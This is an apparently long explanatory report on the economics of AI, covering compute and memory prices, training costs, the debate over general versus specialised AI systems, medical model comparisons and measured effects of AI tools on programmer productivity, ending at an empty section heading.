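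Memory is unlikely to get cheap again soon. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint for DRAM, the main kind of working memory. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4%, so the average price must have risen to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that the market researcher TrendForce expects prices to rise more slowly in 2027 but not to fall. It forecasts increases of 5% to 10% in the first quarter and zero to 5% in each of the last two.

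Higher memory prices could greatly reduce what money buys. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that the big cloud companies' capital expenditure will rise by 50% in 2027 and that memory's share of it will rise from 47% to 68%. If both forecasts are right, these companies' capital spending on everything other than memory will be about 9% lower than in 2026.

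Rents for the newest chips started to fall in late 2026. Renting Nvidia's B300 cost $4.55 an hour in late 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 a few weeks later, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. New American export rules had hit Asian data centres that were counting on Chinese customers, and those data centres were trying to sell their spare capacity in the United States. SpaceX, which also rents out AI chips, cut its short-term price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to ITHome's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力*.

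Computing may be getting cheaper for people running small experiments but not for people training the largest models. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), SpaceX's chief executive Elon Musk says that installations of up to about 5,000 GPUs are getting cheaper while large, tightly connected clusters are getting more expensive. His claim calls for caution because he is a seller with an interest in high prices.

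### A finished task

Someone who uses a model over the internet usually pays by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. Token prices can fall while chip rents rise. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and produces 2 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $1. If the rent rises to $3 but better software and a smaller model let the chip produce 6 million tokens an hour, a million tokens cost 50 cents.

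Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected prices for running models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. To estimate how much of the fall came from better algorithms, they looked only at open models, where competition leaves less room for profit margins to change, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was a factor of about three each year. But they noted that much of the progress in top scores had come from using more expensive models.

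Both findings can be true because newer models often use far more tokens per problem. They may write out long chains of reasoning, or try something, check it and start again. The table below shows an invented case in which the price of a token falls tenfold and the number of tokens used per attempt rises twentyfold.

| | Price per million tokens | Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Attempts that succeed | Cost per success |
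|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | $10 | 100,000 | $1.00 | 20% | $5.00 |
| Equally good model this year | $1 | 100,000 | $0.10 | 20% | $0.50 |
| Best model this year | $1 | 2,000,000 | $2.00 | 80% | $2.50 |

A customer who always wants the best model now pays $2 per attempt instead of $1, even though tokens are ten times cheaper. Each success still costs half as much, because the new model fails less often. A customer who is content with last year's quality saves 90%.

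The last column leaves out the cost of checking whether each attempt succeeded. If a person has to spend $5 worth of time on each check, a success costs $30 with last year's model, $25.50 with the equally good new one and $8.75 with the best model, despite its higher price.

Large users can also run up large bills at low prices. SemiAnalysis reported that it had used billions of tokens in one week at an average of about $5 per million, or $5,000 per billion. It thought the time saved was worth far more. S&P Global Energy now publishes daily prices per GPU-hour and per million output tokens, but a buyer can't work out the cost of a finished task from either.

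### A frontier training run

Training the best models has become far more expensive. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* estimated that training the original Transformer, the 2017 model whose design underlies today's language models, cost about $900. For models released in 2023, it estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The report calculated these figures by multiplying the estimated hours of chip time by what a cloud company would have charged for them.

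A developer that owns its chips can reuse them for the next model, so Cottier and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, charged each training run only for the part of the chips' useful life that it used up. By this method, the cost of the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. They calculated that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

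All this happened while computation was getting cheaper. Developers spent the savings, and a great deal more money, on training bigger models. Cheaper hardware lowers the cost of repeating last year's training run, but frontier developers have mostly wanted to go beyond it.

A good model need not cost that much. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. At $2.95, it would cost $8.2 million.

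A much larger training run might use about 48,000 GB300 chips for 90 days, or 104 million chip-hours. SemiAnalysis equates that many chips with a 100-megawatt contract. At the B300 market rents quoted above, the run would have cost about $470 million in late 2025 and $745 million a year later, an increase of more than half. This is only a rough illustration, because companies with long contracts or their own data centres would probably pay less.

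Almost no one can afford to spend as much on computing as the biggest buyers now do. ITHome reports that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, is due to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for compute from December 2026. Each monthly payment would be four times the cost of the illustrative run.

### Who gained?

University researchers can do more than people often assume, but not at the frontier. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) surveyed academics about the chips they could use and measured how long known models would take to train on those chips. They found that, with better settings, four GPUs could train Pythia-1B, a small language model, in 18 days. The original training took 64 GPUs three days, more than twice the total chip time.

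Rising rental prices have reduced how much computing a grant can buy. A $100,000 grant would have rented eight H100s for ten months at $1.70 per chip per hour, but at $2.95 it rents them for only about six. Even ten months on eight H100s provides less than a thousandth of the chip time that the illustrative frontier run needs, and the H100 is slower than the chip used in that run.

The terms of rental can matter as much as the price. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU. Half the providers it asked could not supply even a 64-GPU cluster of H100s or H200s, and some large neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers. Most providers preferred contracts of at least a year, typically with a quarter paid up front. Such contracts may suit a company with steady needs, but they are awkward for a research group that wants a cluster for three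 weeks.

Some universities subsidise computing for their researchers. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* mentions one in north-western China that charges 1.2 yuan an hour for an RTX 4090, a gaming card, compared with 1.92 yuan on a commercial platform. SMM warns against comparing the two prices directly, because the university's reflects subsidies and different costs. A single university is also weak evidence about academic access in general.

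People who only want to run a model have gained much more. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained numbers that make them work, so anyone can download and run one without paying for its training. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best open-weight models that fit on a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, matched the world's best models from six to twelve months earlier. That comparison used benchmark scores, which may overstate how well a small model does on unfamiliar work.

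The memory shortage threatens this gain as well. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that makers of consumer electronics are finding it increasingly hard to absorb the higher costs. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents for the RTX PRO 6000, an Nvidia workstation card, had risen by about 65% since January.

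Open-weight models follow the frontier more closely when their size isn't limited. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best closed models by an average of about three months on its index of general capability. Most people can't run the largest of them at home, but a university or small company can rent a server or pay one of the many firms that compete to run them.

Cheah observed in 2024 that these free models had led many smaller companies to give up training their own from scratch, because adapting an open one was cheaper and worked better. He guessed that fewer than 50 teams in the world were still in the market for the 16 or more servers such training usually takes. So cheap access let far more people use and modify general-purpose models, though fewer built them from scratch.

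The delay also depends on whether the developers of open models can get enough chips. Two of the best-known open model families, GLM and Kimi, come from the Chinese companies Z.AI and Moonshot AI. In late November 2026, EconoTimes reported that American limits on advanced computing could delay Z.AI's next model from November into 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more.

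## Would specialised programs outsell a general one?

General-purpose models may not find a market even if access to them is cheap, because a buyer with one job to do may prefer a program built for it. For this reason, the computer scientist Nick Szabo argued in a 2011 blog post that even if somebody managed to build an AGI, specialised machines "would soundly beat it in the marketplace".

### Szabo's premises

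His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Modern economies owe their productivity to extreme specialisation.
2. Computing has always advanced one operation at a time: first arithmetic, then logic, then accounting, typesetting and so on.
3. A method that exploits what people know about one kind of problem can be vastly faster than a method meant for every problem.
4. So specialised programs will do any paid job better and more cheaply than a general one.

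The premise about economies is true of people, but it may not apply to software. People specialise largely because learning takes years and skills can't be copied from one person to another. A surgeon who also wants to practise law has to spend years at law school, whereas a company that has taught a program both skills can copy it as often as it likes. Surgeons and lawyers also start out with the same kind of brain, so human specialists are general learners who have taken narrow jobs. One of Szabo's critics asked why evolution had produced humans if specialised intelligence always wins. The critic answered that specialised methods are more efficient when they exist, but they are hard to invent, so often nobody has one.

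The premise about history described computing well in 2011. Szabo's example was ELIZA, a 1960s chat program that fooled some of its users. He thought that after four decades of hardware improvement, chat programs fooled barely a larger share of people, so this skill was improving far more slowly than chips were getting cheaper. Language models no longer fit that pattern, because training one model on text of every kind produces many skills at once. That refutes the premise as a general rule, but Szabo's conclusion was about AGI, which today's models are not.

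Szabo based the premise about speed on the theory of computation, citing AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learner that weighs every computable explanation of what it observes. No computer could run AIXI, and he noted that even a version with a time limit needs time that grows exponentially with the environment it studies. Ordinary algorithms for known problems are far faster. But this is an argument against a machine that starts with no knowledge. A language model starts from an enormous body of human writing, so it already has plenty of knowledge about the environment it works in. It is general in that it does many jobs people care about, which is much easier than coping with every conceivable universe.

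### What his readers answered

One reader replied that the demand already existed. Google wanted to answer any question a user might ask, and people would obviously want such a service even in a market full of specialised programs. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody wants generality, but it doesn't show that such a service needs a general program. It could pass arithmetic to a calculator and addresses to a map program without the user knowing or caring.

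Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in the same thread that a general system only has to earn more than its resources cost, and need not beat every specialised system. He added that humans are absurdly inefficient general intelligences who use computers profitably while understanding almost nothing of what goes on inside them. A general program could use specialised tools in the same way.

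Szabo answered that humans are themselves bundles of specialised techniques, some inherited and some learned from parents, schools and jobs. He thought a newly built AGI would face quadrillions of programs already tuned to their work and would find almost nothing useful left to learn. Another reader asked whether somebody would eventually build a general system, even if specialised ones came first. Szabo replied that by then specialised software would be doing practically all the intellectual work.

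This part of the dispute depends on who would write the quadrillions of programs. Szabo assumed they would exist before AGI arrived. Bostrom thought it infeasible to create special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy, and expected some tasks to change before programmers had finished.

### No free lunch

People who doubt that generality is possible often cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. Roughly, the theorems show that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average on cases outside their training data.

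Suppose, for example, that a world is described by the answers to three yes-or-no questions, so there are eight possible worlds. A program sees the first two answers and must guess the third. Whatever the first two answers are, the third is "yes" in one world and "no" in another, so any rule for guessing is right in four of the eight worlds.

The theorems are correct, but they give all eight worlds equal weight. Real problems have structure. Unsupported objects fall, and a word that means "dog" on one page usually means "dog" on the next. A method that assumes such regularities can do better on every problem people face and worse only on random ones that nobody would pay to solve. The theorems also apply to specialised methods, which do better only where their built-in assumptions are right. They don't cover the cost of building a program, which matters a great deal to a buyer.

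### Services instead of an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler accepted that people would want very general abilities but doubted that they would want them in one system. He pictured a growing collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, such as translating, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* illustrates the idea with the human body, which can run, lift and fight. Engineers who wanted those abilities built cars, cranes and guns, and had no reason to combine them.

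Drexler argued that customers value AI for the services it performs, and that no single service needs every ability. New demands would keep appearing, so someone would have to be able to develop new services, but he saw development as a service too, and one that AI could increasingly automate. The collection of services could therefore eventually cover everything an AGI would do. He concluded that AGI agents, by which he meant single self-modifying systems that pursue goals in the world, "offer no compelling value".

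Drexler's conclusion is narrower than Szabo's. He wrote that "comprehensive" in his comprehensive AI services means practically the same as "general" in AGI, and he allowed for a coordinating service that would make the collection of services look seamless to its users. Such a collection could do nearly all mental work, so it would count as AGI on the definition used here. His argument gives investors a reason to avoid one design, but they would still have reason to pay for general ability.

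Some jobs don't fit the services model easily. Slate Star Codex gives the example of planning a defence against nuclear attack, where people have few past cases to learn from and rely on common sense from many other fields. Drexler answered that this kind of broad reasoning can also be a service. That seems right, but then at least one service has to be very general.

In 2023 Drexler wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but that a single general language model had turned out to provide many different ones. He thought this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his claim that one general system would be more complicated to build. He still saw no persuasive case that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than several AI systems working together.

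### Would buyers prefer an agent?

Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the market will favour systems that act for themselves. He was answering Holden Karnofsky's earlier proposal that AI could work like Google Maps, which shows a route and leaves the driving to the user. But several people who saw Slate Star Codex's review before publication also raised the essay as an objection to Drexler.

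Part of the argument is that human decisions slow a process down. If they take up half the time, faster software can never make the whole process more than twice as fast. As the software improves, removing the person brings a larger gain. Branwen also says that people want results rather than advice. A driver, for example, wants to reach a destination, and directions are only a substitute for that.

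Branwen adds that acting makes a system more capable. A program that can choose which examples to study, or try things out, learns more than one that receives a fixed set of data. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict human players' moves, which brought it to about professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen also offers a quick proof that an agent can never do worse than a program that only gives advice, because the agent can always choose to do the same. He admits that the proof assumes enough data for the agent to learn when acting is unhelpful.

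This is good evidence that buyers want autonomy, but an autonomous program need not be general. AlphaGo is an agent that plays only one game. High-frequency trading programs and YouTube's recommendation system, two of Branwen's other examples, are also narrow agents. A firm could accept his whole argument and still buy only specialised agents.

His point about delay does favour generality when a job mixes many kinds of work. Suppose a person takes an hour to arrange a conference and spends ten minutes of it copying results between a travel program, a budget program and an email program. However fast the three programs become, the job will still take at least ten minutes. A single system that handles all three parts would remove the copying. Drexler's coordinating service would too, but it would have to understand travel, budgets and email well enough to notice when something had gone wrong.

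### A simple cost model

The dispute is partly about money, and a small model makes clear which quantities matter. Say that a general model costs *F* to build and another *a* to adapt to each task, including testing. A specialised system costs *S* for each task. If running costs and quality are equal, the general model is cheaper for *n* tasks when

*F* + *a* × *n* < *S* × *n*

or, rearranged, when *n* is greater than *F* / (*S* − *a*).

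The figures here are invented for illustration. Let *F* be $1 billion, *a* $0.1 million and *S* $5 million. Each extra task then saves $4.9 million, so the general model is cheaper above about 204 tasks. Suppose the general model also costs $0.01 more per use and customers use it 100 billion times in all. This adds $1 billion to its cost and doubles the threshold to about 408 tasks.

| Assumption | Tasks needed for the general model to win |
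|---|---|
| Base case | 204 |
| General model costs $0.01 more per use, over 100 billion uses | 408 |
| Specialised systems cost $0.5 million each instead of $5 million | 2,500 |
| Tasks change, so developers do the work for each task five times | 41 |
| Somebody else has already paid for the general model | 1 |

Drexler's position matches the row with cheap specialised systems. Critics objected that so many separate systems would be expensive to develop, and he answered that AI would take over the development. If *S* falls as far as *a*, the general model never becomes cheaper. Bostrom's objection about changing tasks matches the next row, but that row understates the general model's cost because developers often replace general models too. If they also paid *F* five times, the threshold would return to 204. The last row roughly describes a company that downloads an open-weight model.

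*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an essay written for a forecasting prize, restates Szabo's view as a bet that 1,000 narrow networks would beat a single AGI at any real business or military objective, given equal data and computing power. The essay offers no measurements, and the bet leaves out the work of designing 1,000 networks. In the base case, 1,000 specialised systems cost $5 billion and the general model costs $1.1 billion. Over 100 billion uses, the general model would be cheaper overall unless it cost at least 3.9 cents more per use.

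How users are spread across tasks matters more than their total number. Once the general model exists, giving it one more task saves $4.9 million in development but costs $0.01 more per use, so the saving is gone after 490 million uses. A specialised program therefore makes sense for a task that people do billions of times, such as filtering spam, while the general model handles the thousands of rarer ones. Those rarer tasks can be enough to pay for the general model, which recovers its $1 billion after about 208 of them if each has 10 million uses.

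Better quality has the same effect as a lower running cost. If the specialised program's answer is worth 5 cents more to the customer, the general model loses the market for any task with more than 98 million uses. *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems* points out that in software the best product can earn many times as much as the second best. Where it does, a small advantage in quality is worth a lot to whichever kind of system has it.

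The same essay raises a problem with *a*. A company can test a program for a few tasks thoroughly before each release, but nobody knows how to write a complete set of tests for a system meant to do any task. Buyers who need reliability will have to test the general model on their own work and retest it whenever the developer changes it. If that costs nearly as much as building a specialised program, the general model loses most of its advantage.

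### General models against medical ones

Many direct comparisons from 2025 and 2026 test today's general-purpose models against specialised medical ones. Most of the medical models are general models that have been fine-tuned (trained further) on medical material, so the comparisons show whether specialising a general model is worthwhile. They are weaker evidence about Szabo's narrow machines, which would have no general model inside them.

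A fine-tuned model usually does better than the same model before the extra training. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports relative gains of about 17% and 20% for two medical models over the general models they were built from. In *Medmarks* (2026), a large set of medical tests, fine-tuning improved scores on most of the datasets.

Specialised models do not always outperform general ones. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested whether models could judge the quality of biomedical research. Medical and general versions scored about the same, with the general version ahead in several pairs, and only one difference was statistically significant. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with its general counterpart. The medical version understood medical jargon less well and was more overconfident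 about it. The researchers found that fine-tuning had made the model rely too heavily on a few of the parts of the network that respond to jargon, rather than reorganising its knowledge.

Even a real gain may not last, because general models keep improving. Qwen3-8B, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba with no medical tuning, had the highest average score in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. The smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking beat several larger medical models, although a medical model came first on one of the hardest tests. In *Medmarks*, a newer general model was slightly ahead of a medical one on one part of the test suite, with a win rate of 0.559 to 0.552, but the medical model was clearly ahead on the other part, at 0.476 to 0.413.

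A company that pays for a medical model may be buying a lead that ends when the next general model comes out. It can renew the lead by fine-tuning the new model, and *Medmarks* predicts that adapting the best general models would bring further gains. That would keep specialised products on the market, but each would depend on somebody continuing to develop general models. This weakens Szabo's argument that specialised programs make the general one unnecessary.

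The advantage also varies within medicine. *MEDSYN* (2026) asked models to diagnose complicated cases from several kinds of evidence, including images. In heart and lung medicine, medical models were right 64.1% of the time, against 60.0% for the leading companies' closed general models and 46.2% for open general models about ten times the size of the medical ones. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning teaches links such as the one between the shape of a heart trace and what the heart is doing. But the closed general models were the most consistent across all eight specialties, so a cardiology clinic might reasonably choose a medical model and a family doctor a general one.

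For medical images, the appeal of a specialised program depends on whether the buyer is willing to train a general one further. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) first tested both kinds of model without further training. The medical ones did somewhat better on average, but the difference could easily have been chance. The researchers then fine-tuned the general models on each task. On their scale, 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. The general models rose from 50.4% to 84.5% on a set of chest X-rays, close to the best medical model. On eye images they averaged 77.9%, against 75.9% for the strongest medical model, and on the remaining sets they were well ahead of it.

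Without adaptation, the general model could not read the X-rays at all, so a buyer in the cost model who refused to pay *a* would have concluded that only a specialised system works. Once the general model was modestly adapted, the specialised models' expensive medical training gave them little advantage over it.

Hospitals can use general and specialised models together, so a sale of one kind isn't necessarily a lost sale for the other. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines evidence from general language models and specialised medical models, and calls in a doctor when it is too uncertain. On three clinical tasks, the combination did significantly better than either kind of model alone. This arrangement resembles the one Drexler described.

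None of these results comes from routine care. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes that there is no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently beat general ones in daily practice. Several of the models compared are small, and some do badly in absolute terms. One medical model in *CareMedEval dataset* picked exactly the right set of answers only 13% of the time. The results also may not carry over from medicine to law, finance or programming, where the data and the consequences of mistakes are different.

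### Cheap models for easy questions

A company can also save money by sending easy requests to a small model and only the hard ones to a large one. Suppose a request costs 1 cent on the large model and 0.1 cents on the small one. If 80% of requests go to the small model, the average cost falls to 0.28 cents, a saving of 72%.

The saving depends on sorting requests accurately. If 1% of all requests go to the small model by mistake, and each resulting error costs the customer $1, the errors cost an average of 1 cent per request, which is more than the company saved. Routing therefore suits work in which mistakes cost little or are easy to notice.

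Services that route simple questions to a small model often use a general one, so routing does not necessarily favour specialised programs. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT sent simple questions to a quick model and difficult ones to a slower model that reasoned for longer. Both could handle any subject. This kind of routing reduces spending on the largest models without reducing demand for general models.

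### Driving and proteins

Szabo's argument works best for jobs that come up constantly, need data that general models lack, and have a fixed form, such as driving. A car has to react within a fraction of a second, for hours every day, using a computer that fits in the vehicle. Drexler describes how a manufacturer can gather experience from its whole fleet, train one driving system centrally and send it back to every car. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one. A general model trained mostly on text would start without this experience.

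Predicting the shape of a protein is another such job. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks and predicts how the chain folds. Its developers designed the network around the geometry of the problem and trained it on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined by experiment, a combination of design and data that reading every biology textbook would not replace.

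A general model can still use AlphaFold, much as Branwen suggested in Szabo's comment thread. A biologist could ask it to choose forty candidate proteins, run AlphaFold on each and summarise the results. AlphaFold would make all the predictions, but Google DeepMind gives those away, so all the revenue might go to the general model's developer.

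## Does general-purpose AI raise output where it is used?

A general-purpose model could replace all its specialised rivals and still raise its customers' output very little, because somebody has to check what it produces and the rest of the job may take as long as before. Nobody can test this on AGI, so all the measurements concern today's general-purpose models. The best measurements come from programming, where AI use is furthest advanced and computers log almost every step of the work.

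### Experienced programmers, with and without AI

Early experiments found large gains. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), researchers asked programmers to write a small web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, which at the time only suggested code, took about 56% less time than those without it. But the task was short, self-contained and the same for everyone.

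In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested AI on the ordinary work of 16 programmers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose which of 246 tasks the programmers could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The programmers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. Before starting, they expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. At those rates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would seem to take 80 minutes with it but really take about 119. Surveys of whether people think AI makes them more productive are therefore weak evidence of whether it does.

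METR, the research organisation behind this trial, began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

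METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

This could hide a large effect. As an invented example, suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks programmers submit, which make up 70% of their work, and 50% on the tasks they hold back. The true saving would then be about 18%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis that deliberately leans towards high speedups, gets a similar figure, 20%.

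The change from 19% slower to 18% faster isn't a reliable measure of progress either, because only 10 of the original 16 programmers returned, and they brought different tasks. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by counting merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging adds it to the product.

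The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company may explain part of that rise, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, relative to colleagues' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026.

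Even that estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, estimate average gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that engineers did not meet the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers conclude that the engineers were not simply gaming the target, but the researchers did not measure the value of the added code.

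The price of the extra output is easier to estimate. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code, its main AI tool. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, the average developer would have submitted about 30 pull requests a month without it, so AI added 14, at about $61 each. If a developer costs $15,000 a month, each pull request would cost about $495 without AI and $358 with it. That is a good bargain if the added pull requests are as valuable as the others and reviewing them costs nothing extra.

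Conditions at the company were unusually favorable for AI. It paid for the tools without limiting their use, and He and colleagues suggest treating its results as an upper bound. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but the estimated gain in older ones was only 12%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits the first METR trial, whose programmers also worked on mature projects. Firms with mostly older code may therefore gain much less from the same tools.

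### More code, but not more use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced AI's gains from lines of code through to finished software. They combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of when they started using AI. They matched each developer with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the developers' activity after they adopted every available kind of AI tool, as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools.

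| Stage of the work | Activity compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Comparing 180% more commits with 30% more releases is slightly unfair, because the commits include work by agents that complete whole tasks on their own. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that these agents cannot release software directly, so the researchers did not calculate their effect on releases. The earlier tools alone raised commits by 140%, which is the better figure to compare with the 30%, though the gap is still very large.

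Demirer and colleagues then looked at four places where people get software: Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 on all of them except SourceForge, where it changed little. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps didn't reach even a modest number of users. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not discovered them yet, and the data don't show which.

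Total app use may not rise even if AI improves apps, because people have limited time to spend on their phones and better apps may just replace old ones. The study also leaves out software that firms write for themselves, which doesn't appear in app stores and is where AI may help most. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey report by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with AI coding tools.

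### Profits have hardly moved

The same survey covered 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. But only 37% of all respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit. IT Brief Australia reported that this share was 39% in the 2025 survey. The share reporting gains of at least 5% of profit stayed at about 6%.

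Meanwhile, 80% said that AI had made them personally more productive. The programmers in the first METR trial mistakenly believed the same. But the two answers can both be right. If an analyst finishes a report by noon and spends the afternoon on a second report that nobody reads, the analyst is more productive but the firm earns no more.

Output can rise while profits stay flat. If AI halves every accountancy firm's cost of preparing a tax return, competition may push the price down until clients get most of the benefit. The survey also records only whether AI had any effect on profit, so a firm whose gain doubled would give the same answer as last year.

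Tinkoff and colleagues say that the few firms that do well in the survey redesign their work instead of adding AI to existing processes. McKinsey sells advice on reorganising companies around AI, which is a reason to doubt this explanation, though it doesn't make the flat result false. Successful firms may simply have more money and better managers, who would also be more likely to redesign work.

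A review of firm-level evidence published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, reports that gains from AI seem to come mainly through innovation and demand rather than cost cutting. A firm that uses AI to offer a new service, for example, might raise its output without lowering its costs.

### Checking costs

In the break-even formula, the supervision cost *s* stays the same when compute gets cheaper. This is central to the theory in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026). The cost of automating a task falls as compute and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. As the gap between these costs widens, AI can do more and more work that nobody can afford to check.

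Suppose a lawyer charges $200 an hour and needs two hours to write a contract, so it costs $400. If AI drafts it for $1 and the lawyer checks the draft in 40 minutes for $133, the client saves two-thirds. If AI then becomes a hundred times cheaper, the client saves only another 99 cents.

Catalini and colleagues think this explains why the first popular uses were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. They also expect competition to lead firms to skip checking longer work, because the firm gets the saving at once, while the mistakes may surface much later and hurt somebody else.

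Their paper is theoretical, but programming provides some evidence. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no outside review or comment.

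So far the company has not seen obvious harm. Its programmers did not undo a larger share of their changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the old reviewing was unnecessary, or AI does it well enough. But He and colleagues call these measures coarse, because they would miss outages and code that gets harder to maintain. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checking another AI's work may share its blind spots.

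The theory is harder to apply to AGI, which could do most of its own checking. Buyers would need people to check its work only where they don't trust it or the law requires a human signature. Catalini and colleagues would reply that trust is what becomes scarce.

### Why faster coding leads to so few releases

Checking is one of several steps that can delay everything after it. Demirer and colleagues use a "weak-link" model, in which a fast step cannot make up for a slow one. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. At an elasticity of zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort, while at a high elasticity, code could largely replace that effort.

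A simplified version with one human step gives a sense of how strong the effect is. Let *X* be the amount of code, *H* the human effort on testing, review and release, and *Y* the output. Both inputs start at 1 and, for illustration, have equal weight. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives:

*Y* = (0.5 × *X*⁻³ + 0.5 × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the amount of code while human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Ten times the code raises it by 26%, and so does an infinite amount. But if programmers use the time they save on coding to put 30% more effort into the later steps, ten times the code raises output by 64%. After the first doubling, moving people to these later steps, which are the bottleneck, raises output far more than improving code generation does. Demirer's similar advice to managers includes using smaller teams and assigning more people to merging, releasing and maintaining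 software.

This model covers tools that leave the later steps to people. An AGI could also test, review and release the software, which would raise *H* as well as *X*. Automating those last steps may bring a bigger gain than automating all the earlier ones. But even AGI could not give customers more time to use new apps.

### Acemoglu's calculation

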